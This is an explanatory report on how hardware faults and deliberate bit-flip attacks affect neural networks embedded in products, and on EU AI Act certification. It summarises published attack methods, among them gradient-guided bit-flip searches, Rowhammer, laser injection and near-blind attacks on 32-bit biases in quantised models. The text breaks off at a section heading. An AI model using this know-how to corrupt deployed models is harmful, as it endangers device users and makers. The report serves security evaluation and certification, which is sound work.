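# Certification of AI systems and the testing of embedded models against hardware faults before deployment

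## Embedded models, hardware faults and certification

An embedded model is a trained neural network that runs on a chip inside a product, such as the microcontroller of a wearable heart monitor or a small accelerator behind a car's camera. The product's memory holds the whole network, which consists of thousands or millions of numbers fixed during training and the code that applies them to each new input. A particle of radiation, a worn memory cell or a person with the right equipment can change one of these numbers or disrupt the calculation, and the product then runs a different network from the one that was trained and tested.

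Certification rules determine whether a maker has to show, before sale, that a product copes with hardware faults, and this question is new for neural networks. *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (Dumont, Hector and colleagues, 2023) opened its abstract with the "upcoming certification actions" for machine learning and the evaluation problems these would raise. The group, from the French electronics institute CEA-Leti and the engineering school Mines Saint-Étienne, had used a laser to disturb a small network on a microcontroller, and wrote from the standpoint of an evaluator rather than an attacker. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft. By the summer of 2024 legislators had adopted it, and CEA-Leti's *Evaluating the robustness of embedded neural network models* (2024) pointed out that certification would have to wait for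 sound evaluation methods.

### One inference on a microcontroller

A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip. Two common ARM designs usually have 128 to 512 kilobytes of SRAM, 512 kilobytes to 4 megabytes of flash, and a clock of 160 to 400 megahertz, according to *te-comp* (Ngo, 2026), a paper on compiling networks for such chips. Flash keeps its contents without power, so it usually stores the program and the network's weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs). SRAM is faster but loses its contents at switch-off. It holds the activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) likewise lists weights and compiled code under flash, and activations, scratch buffers and the program stack under RAM. Larger embedded computers typically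 copy the weights at start-up into DRAM, a denser memory that is often on separate chips.

Embedded devices have little memory for a model. The network in *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025), which listens for a spoken command, has 27,649 parameters. They take up 108 kilobytes at 32 bits each and would need about 27 kilobytes at 8 bits. Storing the numbers in fewer bits, known as quantisation, also saves energy. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying and adding 8-bit integers takes roughly a twentieth of the energy of the same operation on 32-bit floating-point numbers.

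Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* covers one widely used format, in which a stored integer represents the number obtained by subtracting a constant, the zero point, and multiplying the result by another, the scale. Weights run from −127 to 127 with a zero point of 0. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, are stored as 32-bit integers, so even an "8-bit" model contains a few small high-precision tensors.

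An artificial neuron, as Doran (2022), in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, describes it, is a unit that multiplies and accumulates. The processor loads one input from SRAM and one weight from flash into its registers, multiplies them, adds the product to a 32-bit running total, and moves on to the next pair. When the pairs run out, it shrinks the total back to 8 bits and writes it to SRAM for the next layer:

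output = clamp( M × [ b + Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − z) ] + z′ )

Here the wᵢ are the weights, the xᵢ are the inputs with zero point z, b is the bias, M is a factor that combines the scales, and z′ is the zero point of the output. "Clamp" rounds the result and limits it to the range −128 to 127. After the last layer, a classifier has one score for each possible answer, and the device acts on the answer with the highest score. While the chip computes, every value in the formula is held in some physical location, and so is the code that evaluates the formula.

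### From a flipped bit to a wrong action

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

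A weight of 5 is stored in binary as 00000101. If a particle strikes the memory cell that holds the leftmost bit and flips it from 0 to 1, the weight becomes 10000101, which is −123 in the usual code for signed integers. The strike is the fault, and the wrong value is the error. If the matching input is 100 after its zero point is subtracted, the weight's contribution to the running total drops from 500 to −12,300. With a scaling multiplier M of 1/256, the neuron's output falls by 50 of its 256 possible steps. If the particle had flipped the rightmost bit instead, the weight would have become 4, changing the total by 100 and the output by less than half a step, which rounding often removes.

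Even the large error may have no effect. If the input happens to be zero, the product is zero whatever the weight. Many networks set negative sums to zero, so a sum that was already negative can fall further without changing the result. The error may also shift the output scores but leave the right answer with the highest one. Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never reach the outside of a system, because the system has redundancy (sometimes by accident) or overwrites the wrong value before using it. The car fails only if the error affects its behavior, for example if the camera overlooks a pedestrian and the car does not brake. A wrong label is a failure of the model, but the car may still behave correctly because a radar detected the same pedestrian.

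Hardware faults can also delay a model's output or prevent it entirely. A flipped bit in a loop counter or an address can hang the processor, so that the model produces no label. A halt may be the safe outcome for a sorting machine, but it is not for power steering. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a review of 139 papers on neural network reliability, which found that most of the work concerns silently wrong outputs and that hangs and crashes are understudied.

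How long an error lasts depends on where it occurs. A wrong activation in SRAM normally disappears when the next inference overwrites it, but a wrong weight distorts every inference until it is corrected. A weight error can also be temporary. Dumont and colleagues used laser pulses that altered weights only as the processor read them from flash. The stored copy remained intact, so a later check of the memory would have found no error.

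### Where faults come from

Random soft errors come mostly from radiation. A particle passing through an SRAM cell or a flip-flop (a one-bit store inside the processor) frees electric charge, which can flip the bit without damaging the cell. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) describes these errors as rare in a single device and inevitable across a large number of them. For example, if each device had one upset every hundred years, a million devices would have about 27 a day. One particle sometimes flips several neighbouring cells, which can defeat error-correcting codes, the extra bits that let a memory repair small errors.

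A production flaw or gradual wear can leave a memory cell permanently stuck at 0 or 1, and rewriting the correct value does not fix it. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes stuck cells as a common failure in memristive hardware, an experimental technology that stores weights as electrical resistance. Transistors in ordinary chips also age, which is the subject of *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Some designers run memory at a low voltage to save energy, knowingly accepting a higher error rate.

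Deliberate fault injection uses much of the same physics. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes methods ranging from cheap disturbances of the power supply or clock to electromagnetic pulses and lasers, which cost more and can hit a single bit. These methods all require physical access to the device. Rowhammer, which exploits a weakness of DRAM, lets a program flip bits in another program's memory on the same machine without physical access. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of electromagnetic pulses, reports that some of the earliest fault attacks on quantised networks used Rowhammer. A microcontroller that keeps its model in flash is not vulnerable to Rowhammer, but many such devices hang on a wall or lie in a customer's drawer, where physical access is easy.

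Tests for random faults and tests for deliberate attacks need to measure different things. Radiation flips bits regardless of their importance, so a tester can estimate how often a random flip does harm and multiply by how often flips occur. An attacker looks for the few bits that matter most, so an average over all bits underestimates the harm an attack can do.

### Disturbed inputs are a separate problem

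Most research on the "robustness" of AI concerns noisy, unusual or manipulated inputs rather than hardware faults. The best-known case is the adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it, such as a road sign with a few well-placed marks. If f(x; W) stands for the network's answer to input x with weights W, an input disturbance changes only x, whereas a hardware fault typically leaves x unchanged and alters W, an intermediate value or the execution of f itself. A manipulated sign causes errors in cameras that view it, while a corrupted weight affects a single camera, whatever that camera views.

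The distinction between input disturbances and hardware faults is not always clear, because inputs also pass through memory. In a simulation, Dumont and colleagues changed one bit of one pixel in a small photograph of a deer, and the network classified it as a cat. Still, a maker who tests a model against fog, glare and adversarial stickers learns almost nothing about how a flipped bit in its weights would affect it. If a test report certifies "robustness" without naming the disturbance, readers cannot tell which kind was tested.

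### From legal requirement to CE marking

In the European Union, a product with an embedded model goes through the same regulatory process as toys, machinery and medical devices. The process starts with a legal requirement written in general terms. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not specify the technical details.

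Harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, supply the detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker that chooses another method has to show from scratch that it meets those requirements.

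The next step is the conformity assessment. The maker assembles technical documentation, including test results, and compares the product with the requirements. For many products the maker does this alone. For riskier ones, including most medical devices above the lowest class, the law requires the involvement of a notified body, an organisation officially designated to carry out third-party assessments. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the maker's own statement and does not necessarily mean that an authority has seen the product. After the product goes on sale, national authorities responsible for market surveillance can take samples, demand the documentation, and order a correction, withdrawal or recall.

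If a certification standard requires fault injection, the results belong in the certification file. But a manufacturer may be able to comply fully with a standard that mentions only noisy inputs without ever testing the model against bit flips.

In the strict sense, "certification" means that an independent body examines a product and issues a certificate. Notified bodies do this under some laws, and so do separate security schemes. Smartcards are the precedent, since their certification schemes already include physical attacks, as Dumont and colleagues note. For neural networks, Doran saw the main obstacle as demonstrating that the function is correct, which safety certification requires, because people turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot write down what the correct function is. Doran considered running the finished network on a chip a more familiar problem, open to known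 methods such as lockstep, in which two processors execute the same code and a circuit compares their outputs. On that view, resistance to hardware faults is one of the easier parts of certifying an AI product.

In machine learning research, "certified robustness" means a mathematical proof about a network, not approval by an authority. The proof usually guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within a distance ε of x. It assumes that the weights and arithmetic are as written, but a hardware fault can alter either. Some proofs come closer to addressing hardware faults by allowing for changed weights. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* cites one that yields a region of weight changes within which a network keeps its accuracy. However, a flip in the leftmost bit changes an 8-bit weight by 128 steps, half its range, which may be too large for such a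 guarantee to cover. The guarantee also doesn't cover a skipped instruction.

### Why the test has to come before deployment

Developers judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, examples held back from training, but they measure it on working hardware, so the figure doesn't show what happens when the hardware fails. In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), two groups of models had almost the same accuracy, but the group trained with a modified method withstood two to three times as many bit flips before its accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent. Accuracy can still affect how well a model tolerates faults. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* cites experiments on image classifiers in which training accuracy and redundancy in the model could both shift the critical fault rate, the share of faults that change the output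 in a way that matters, by a factor of about ten. This variation is a reason to measure the rate on the model in question.

A case without a neural network shows the consequences of discovering a weakness late. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to the French accident investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. Twenty-two people suffered minor injuries. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In *Single Event Upset*, the STCE, a Belgian centre for solar research, considers a cosmic ray more likely, since no solar particle storm was under way that day. The bit flip itself is suspected but not confirmed, and the American investigation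 was still open when Daniels (2026) reviewed the case in May in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*. Airbus had traced the weakness to a recent software release for one of the flight control computers, and the remedy on most aircraft was to restore the previous version.

About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, and according to STCE, fewer than a hundred were still waiting for it after three days. Airlines can make changes this quickly because each aircraft has a known operator, a maintenance crew and a regulator who can ground it. The maker of a door camera or a vibration sensor often does not know where its devices are, and some of them cannot receive updates. An update can replace the model or add a software check, but it cannot add error correction to a memory chip that was built without it.

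## What random and chosen bit flips do to a network

How far a bit flip moves a stored number depends on the number format and the bit's position. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight can turn 5 into −123, which at a scale of 0.01 is a jump from 0.05 to −1.23. A single flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, or 1.28 at this scale, so the wrong value is about as large as the largest weights the layer may already contain.

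Biases usually stay at 32 bits, so a bit flip can change them by much more. In Google's LiteRT format, the scale of a bias equals the scale of the layer's inputs times the scale of its weights, so the chip can add the bias directly to the running total. With an input scale of 0.02 and a weight scale of 0.01, one step of the bias equals 0.0002. Bit 30 (counting from 0) represents 2³⁰ steps, so flipping it shifts the bias by about 215,000.

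A neuron's running total is b + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − z), so the effects of bit flips in weights and biases can be compared directly. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes its term by 128 × (xᵢ − z). Since xᵢ − z cannot exceed 255, the total shifts by at most 32,640, and it doesn't shift when the input is zero (xᵢ = z). Flipping bit k of the bias shifts the total by 2ᵏ for every input, and 2¹⁵ is already 32,768. Flipping any of the 17 highest bits of a bias can therefore change the total more than any flip in a weight. With the scaling multiplier of 1/256 used earlier, a flip in bit 16 moves the neuron's output by 256 steps, its full range, so the output saturates at its minimum or maximum.

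A bit flip can change a floating-point number even more. The usual 32-bit format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the power of two, and 23 mantissa bits that hold the digits. The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, and flipping its top exponent bit adds 128 to the power, which gives 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. For a number between 1 and 2, the same flip sets every exponent bit to one, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN). Any later sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only makes the number smaller, and most trained parameters are already small.

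### Why most flips have no effect

Rounding removes the smallest changes, and ReLU, the function that sets negative sums to zero, hides many larger ones. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) measured how much ReLU hides in a small floating-point network that reads handwritten digits. Half of the network's parameters had at least one bit that, when flipped, cut accuracy by more than a tenth. When the group replaced ReLU with a variant that lets negative values through, that share rose to 99 per cent.

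Pooling layers often keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. If an error lowers one of four values, the result changes only if that value was the largest. An error that raises a value is more likely to change the result, which is another reason upward errors cause most of the damage.

The last filter is the choice of the highest-scoring class, which is often still right after a bit flip changes the scores. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, describe a case where this filter fails. Their network assigns each pixel of a road scene to one of six classes. Its final scores ranged from about −7 to 12, while the six biases of the last layer were all smaller than 1, so reversing the sign of a bias would rarely change the winning class. Flipping the top exponent bit of a positive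 bias makes its class win at every pixel, and the same flip in a negative bias removes the class. The number of pixels that change depends on how common the class was. They predicted from the class frequencies that such flips would change 37 per cent of pixels on average, and measured 34 per cent.

A network that outputs a quantity, such as a distance or a dose, lacks a classifier's final step of choosing one class, which can prevent an error from changing the output. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, point out that these regression models depend on the size of their internal values as well as their pattern, and that protective methods designed for classifiers can damage them. Results from image classifiers, which make up most of the evidence, may therefore overstate how well a regression model tolerates bit flips.

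Masking also means that flipping a higher bit is not always more dangerous than flipping a lower one. Ma and Bloom cite experiments on small quantised networks in which the higher bit was not the more dangerous one in a large fraction of the pairs compared. A large change may push a sum below zero, where ReLU hides it, while a smaller change from another bit leaves a wrong value that passes through.

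### Random flips

The 2024 road-scene study is among the more detailed on random bit flips in a network meant for embedded use. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested a reference model with 31 million parameters, a version pruned to 1 per cent of that number, and 8-bit versions of both. In simulation, they flipped one parameter bit at a time, with 155,000 flips spread over 100 groups of parameters, and compared the output on only ten test images with that of the fault-free network. They counted any pixel that changed class as an error, which is a strict measure because a few wrong pixels at the edge of a tree matter little to a driver.

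In the floating-point versions, flips of the top exponent bit caused most of the errors. The most sensitive parameters were the multipliers of batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel of the network, because many of them lie between 1 and 2, where flipping that bit produces NaN (not a number). Developers usually merge these multipliers into the neighbouring weights before deployment. In the study, merging removed the worst cases but made the biases larger and more sensitive.

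After quantisation to 8 bits, flips in the weights had almost no effect except in the first layer, and nearly all the harm came from flips in the 32-bit biases. Bias flips below bit 9 caused no errors, those below bit 13 caused very few, and those above bit 16 caused many. These thresholds closely match what the arithmetic of the running total predicts. Biases in the early layers were the most sensitive because errors there pass through more of the network and because this model has shortcuts that carry early values straight to the output.

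Pruning made the network less tolerant of bit flips because it removes the parameters that contribute least, where flips had been harmless. In *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024), the same three researchers found this with three activation functions. They also note that a smaller model usually has less memory exposed to faults. At 20 flips per megabit per billion hours, a rate within the range that chip manufacturers report, the full 8-bit model of about 30 megabytes would suffer one flip in roughly 24 years, and the pruned version one in more than 2,000 years. Pruning therefore raises the harm per flip but reduces the number of flips, so a tester who reports only the harm per flip makes the pruned model look worse than it is.

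More recent measurements on other networks confirm that evenly spread flips do little harm. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped up to 64 random bits in ten quantised models, and the median accuracy barely changed for most of them.

Much higher error rates do break a network. According to *SANAI* (2026), an 8-bit image classifier, ResNet-18, had fallen to random guessing by the time 8 per cent of its bits were wrong, which is some seven million of its roughly 90 million weight bits. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) tested language models whose weights have a single bit each, so that no weight bit matters more than another because of its position. One of them, with 4-bit activations, began to lose accuracy when more than 5 per cent of the weight bits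 were wrong. With 8-bit activations, it declined from 2 per cent onwards and fell to random guessing at 10 per cent, because the same wrong weight then multiplies larger numbers. Error rates this high are a concern for memory that designers deliberately run near the limit of its reliability, but radiation at ground level causes far lower rates.

These figures all come from simulations, but *SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) injected flips into a program running on a real microcontroller, an ARM Cortex-M3. It tested three tiny networks, with 840 or 3,744 weights, that classify satellite images. A debugger flipped random weight bits one after another in a single layer until any answer changed, then restored the weights and started again. As in the road-scene study, the first layers failed after the fewest flips.

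Memory layout also mattered. The processor addresses whole bytes, so a developer can store each 4-bit weight in its own byte or pack two into one. The packed networks failed after fewer flips because every bit of a packed byte carries part of a weight, while half the bits of an unpacked byte are unused. Under radiation, however, the unpacked model collects flips about twice as fast because it occupies twice the memory.

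In *SPINE*, flips in low-order bits caused most of the silently wrong answers, while flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights rarely caused any and tended to crash the program instead. It is not obvious why a wrong weight would crash a program that uses integer arithmetic. The cause may lie in the particular program, but finding out would require tests on other boards. A simulation that only recalculates the network's outputs would have missed these crashes.

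The usual fault model flips one bit at a time, which is a simplification. Ma and Bloom assumed that a third of particle strikes flip two or more neighbouring bits and that a strike flips 2.65 bits on average. They based this distribution on a published simulation of memory cells. Because neighbouring bits often belong to the same weight or to adjacent weights, such a strike affects the model differently from two or three scattered flips.

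### Searching for the worst bits

Random tests reveal little about the damage an attacker could do by choosing which bits to flip. To find out how many parameters would be worth attacking, Hong and colleagues studied 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point parameters. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent of its original value. They tested every bit in eight small models, but only samples of 20,000 parameters in the largest models, because testing one network in full would have taken 942 days.

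Hong and colleagues found that in most models between 40 and 50 per cent of parameters were vulnerable, and that most models had at least one parameter where a single flip destroyed over 90 per cent of the accuracy. In the five models for which they compared directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did such damage. Each vulnerable parameter typically had just one dangerous bit, the top exponent bit. An attacker who can target that bit succeeds almost half the time without knowing anything else about the model. Hong and colleagues conservatively put the chance for a random flip at about 1.3 per cent.

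Quantised weights have no exponent, so flipping one bit is seldom enough, and the attacker has to find a damaging combination. Trying every combination of 13 bits among 93 million is impossible. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, used gradients to guide the search. A gradient estimates how much the network's error would grow if a given number changed slightly. Training uses gradients to reduce the error, while the attack uses them to rank bits by how much flipping them should increase it. The attack then tests the top-ranked bits, keeps the most harmful flip and repeats the process on the damaged network.

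Thirteen flips found in this way reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. One hundred random flips in the same model lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Two larger networks of the same family needed 11 flips each, and AlexNet, an older design, needed 17. These numbers are medians of five trials.

Rakin and colleagues made assumptions that greatly favour the attacker, who knows the architecture and every weight, can calculate gradients, and has a sample of 128 or 256 inputs, but has no access to the training data. They also assumed that every chosen bit would flip. Keeping the weights secret is a weak defence for an embedded product, because the customer holds a copy of the model in the device and may be able to read it out, or the maker may have started from a public model.

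### Rowhammer as a source of flips

In both 2019 papers, Rowhammer is the intended physical means of flipping bits. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory refreshes its rows of cells at regular intervals. Reading one row very often between refreshes makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster, and weak cells there can change value. An ordinary program can cause this by reading its own memory.

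An attacker can flip only the bits in weak memory cells, which are sparse, differ in position from chip to chip, and in many cases flip in one direction only. Hong and colleagues simulated attacks by someone sharing a cloud machine with the victim, using recorded data from 12 memory set-ups in which the number of flips from 0 to 1 ranged from 1,365 to 21,538. An attacker who knew the model and controlled the position of the flip could always find a suitable weak cell, after a median of 64 attempts. A "blind" attacker, with neither that knowledge nor that control, still seriously damaged a large floating-point model in an average of 15.6 of 25 runs. On the most vulnerable set-up, 24 runs succeeded, compared with a single run on one of the least vulnerable.

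This scarcity limits a search like that of Rakin and colleagues, because the bits it chooses must coincide with weak cells. Abumandour and colleagues calculated the odds for a memory in which one cell in 100 million is weak. If the attacker can choose among m blocks of 4 kilobytes and each cell is weak with probability p, the chance of hitting one particular bit is roughly mp. With a gigabyte of memory to choose from, that is 0.26 per cent. For r particular bits in separate blocks, the chance falls to about (mp/r)ʳ, which for 28 bits is around 10⁻¹¹³. If the attack can use a flip at any of several hundred or thousand positions in a block, the chance is between 95 and 100 per cent for the six image and speech models in the calculation.

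### The high-precision tensors

Such an attack is possible because quantised models contain small tensors in which almost any bit flip may do serious harm. Abumandour and colleagues examined six convolutional networks for images and speech, with 22,600 to 23.5 million parameters, and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The convolutional networks have 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases. The language models keep their normalisation weights, which rescale values between layers, in floating point.

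In ResNet18, one random flip in a high-precision tensor reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip in a quantised tensor. The high-precision flip also changed a median of 54 per cent of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth, compared with 1 per cent for the quantised flip. A wrong bias shifts a whole channel on every input, and later layers combine that channel with all the others.

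To measure the effect of several flips, the group picked random bits from the high-precision tensors only and flipped them one after another, stopping at 32 flips for the convolutional networks and 64 for the language models. A run succeeded if accuracy on 1,000 test examples fell to the level of always giving the most common answer. The group did 1,000 runs on each model and assumed ideal placement, in which every selected bit does flip.

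The attack succeeded in 81.5 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The highest median number of flips was 24, for one of the language models. Among the convolutional networks, ResNet50 needed the most, with a median of 14, while four others needed 2 to 4. These medians cover only successful runs, so they slightly understate the number of flips needed for models on which the attack sometimes failed. The language models needed more flips because most bits of a floating-point number belong to the mantissa, and flipping them has little effect.

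The attacker in this study needs to know the model's architecture and tensor shapes, but does not need weights, gradients or test data. Retraining the model does not stop the attack, because it does not change which parameters are biases. When the researchers kept training the six convolutional networks for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in every run on four of them. ResNet50 was the least affected, but its mean accuracy still fell from 96.1 to 24.6 per cent.

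Abumandour and colleagues then carried out the attack on an Intel server with two ordinary memory modules that had built-in Rowhammer protection. The attack ran as an unprivileged program beside the victim's. With 32 prepared blocks of memory, the median accuracy of all ten models fell to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing, and fewer than 3 per cent of runs crashed the victim's program.

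| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Access | Where the flips took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, targeted | Which parameters are vulnerable | Program on the same machine, with control over the position of the flip | Simulation with data from 12 memory set-ups |
| Hong and colleagues, blind | None | Program on the same machine, without control over the position | Same simulation |
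| Rakin and colleagues | Architecture, all weights, gradients, a sample of inputs | Ability to flip any chosen bit | Simulation |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Architecture and tensor shapes | Unprivileged program on the same machine, with the target tensors in DRAM | Simulation and a real server |

The server attack does not carry over to a microcontroller that keeps its model in flash and on-chip SRAM, and Abumandour and colleagues place on-chip memory outside the scope of their method. The biases are still sensitive on such a device, because their sensitivity comes from the number format and not from the type of memory. An attacker who could hit a 32-bit bias in flash with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse would do the same harm.

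Earlier work had pointed towards this weakness. The road-scene study found in 2024 that only the biases were sensitive in its 8-bit networks, and Abumandour and colleagues cite an even older attack that changed a single bias to produce a particular wrong answer. The 2026 experiments extend the evidence to ten models and several number formats, and show that an attacker can exploit the weakness almost blindly.

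### Does quantisation make a model resilient?

Several studies found that networks with integer weights tolerate bit flips better than those with floating-point weights. When Hong and colleagues converted a digit classifier to 8-bit integers, the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 49 per cent to zero. *The Weight of a Bit* reports that electromagnetic pulses aimed at a memory chip severely reduced the accuracy of floating-point image classifiers but did less damage to integer versions. Rakin and colleagues saw a floating-point ResNet-18 collapse after one flip in the top exponent bit of a randomly chosen weight, while the 8-bit version lost 0.6 points of accuracy after 100 random flips.

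These findings hold when flips are spread evenly over all the bits of a model. In the convolutional networks of Abumandour and colleagues, the 8-bit tensors contain between 90.3 and 99.8 per cent of the parameter bits, so a random flip nearly always hits a bit where it has little effect. Ma and Bloom say that quantisation removes most of the catastrophic failures but makes each remaining bit more significant.

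Quantisation does not protect a network against chosen flips, even when they are all in the quantised weights. The 13 flips chosen by Rakin and colleagues were all in 8-bit weights, and in further tests with 4, 6 and 8 bits they found no clear relation between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips needed. Flips in tensors left at high precision avoid the protection entirely. When Abumandour and colleagues reduced the weights of two image classifiers to 6 or 4 bits, accuracy still fell to the level of random guessing in 94.6 to 98.7 per cent of runs, because the biases had stayed at 32 bits.

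The digit classifier with no vulnerable parameters seems to contradict this, but Hong and colleagues describe converting the parameters of all layers to 8 bits. If that included the biases, the model had no high-precision tensor to hit. The test also covered only single flips. Conversion tools differ in how they store biases. According to the road-scene study, LiteRT's predecessor, TensorFlow Lite, uses 32 bits and AMD's tool uses 8, with almost no difference in accuracy on the study's network. Two makers can therefore both describe a product as running an "8-bit model" when only one of the products has the sensitive tensors.

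Even for random flips, the benefit may shrink in the smallest models. In DS-CNN, a speech-command network with 22,600 parameters, 9.7 per cent of the bits are in 32-bit tensors, and 64 random flips reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of runs. On average, about six of those flips would land in these sensitive tensors. The four language models also failed in up to 12.5 per cent of such runs, too often to be explained by random hits on their tiny high-precision tensors. The cause may be the scale that these formats store for each block of weights, since one flip there alters the whole block.

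A rough estimate suggests that a model like DS-CNN may gain little from 8-bit weights. In the floating-point models of Hong and colleagues, about half of the parameters had one dangerous bit, an average of 0.5 per parameter. DS-CNN has nearly 0.9 bits in 32-bit tensors for every 8-bit weight. If about half of those bits are dangerous, as the arithmetic of the running total suggests, there are around 0.4 dangerous bits per weight, hardly better than in floating point. In a network whose 32-bit tensors hold only 0.2 per cent of the bits, the same estimate gives less than 0.01. The estimate mixes different networks and definitions of harm, so it cannot replace a measurement, but it is relevant in practice because manufacturers put speech-command networks of this size on microcontrollers.

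## What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its robustness requirements cover only "high-risk" AI systems, so European law does not require every maker of a device with an embedded model to measure its resistance to hardware faults. A speech-command network in a kitchen radio is not covered, however poorly it tolerates bit flips, but a network of the same size in a medical device may be.

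### How an embedded model becomes high-risk

One way an AI system can be classified as high-risk is through EU product law. Under Article 6(1), as the European Commission explains in its guidance, the system must meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. That product must also require a third-party conformity assessment before sale.

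*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. AI that serves only comfort, efficiency, user assistance or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous.

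Hardware faults can therefore matter at the classification stage, before any robustness requirement applies. To classify a model, the maker has to know what it does when it fails. For example, a model that adjusts a lift's motor to save energy has no safety purpose. But if a flipped bit in one of its biases could make it command a violent acceleration, its failure endangers people and it is a safety component. If a separate circuit limits the acceleration whatever the model outputs, the maker has a good argument that the model is not a safety component.

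The amendment also excludes products that need a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as their use of radio spectrum. For example, a wireless door camera does not become high-risk just because a third party has to check its transmitter.

The other route to the high-risk class is the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. Those most likely to involve embedded models are remote biometric identification, for example by a camera that recognises faces in a crowd, and safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Article 6* on the European Commission's site, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider (the Act's term for the company that puts the system on the market under its name) must document this assessment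 and register the system. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Borderline cases will depend partly on guidelines that the Commission had to issue by 2 February 2026. It did not publish the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) until May, two months before the new definition of a safety component became law. The law firm Gowling WLG advised businesses to use the draft as a guide, although even the final version will not be binding (*Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*, 2026).

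### Cars, aircraft and machines

Annex I has two sections, and Article 15, the Act's article on robustness, applies directly only to products in Section A, which include toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B lists the laws on cars, aircraft, trains, ships and tractors. Almost none of the Act applies to these products. The exceptions are mainly the classification rule, a new provision on testing in real-world conditions, and the articles that amend the sector laws.

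Those amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for each sector. Until it does so, Article 15 does not apply to a network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, although this is among the embedded models whose failure could do the most harm. Under the preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the sector laws are expected to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course", with no date given. "Take into account" also gives the Commission wide discretion. In aviation, it must respect the sector's technical particularities and not interfere with existing authorities and procedures.

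The AI Act originally listed machinery in Section A of Annex I. Disagreement over Annex I held up the reform in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the final text moved machinery to Section B, but on stricter terms than cars or aircraft. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers can rely on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that manufacturers in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine.

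Article 15 may not apply in full even to products covered by the laws in Section A. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify cases in which a product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the AI Act's matching requirements. For example, if it decided that medical device law already deals adequately with faults, makers of medical devices would have to follow that law's requirements on faults rather than those in Article 15.

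### The duties that bear on faults

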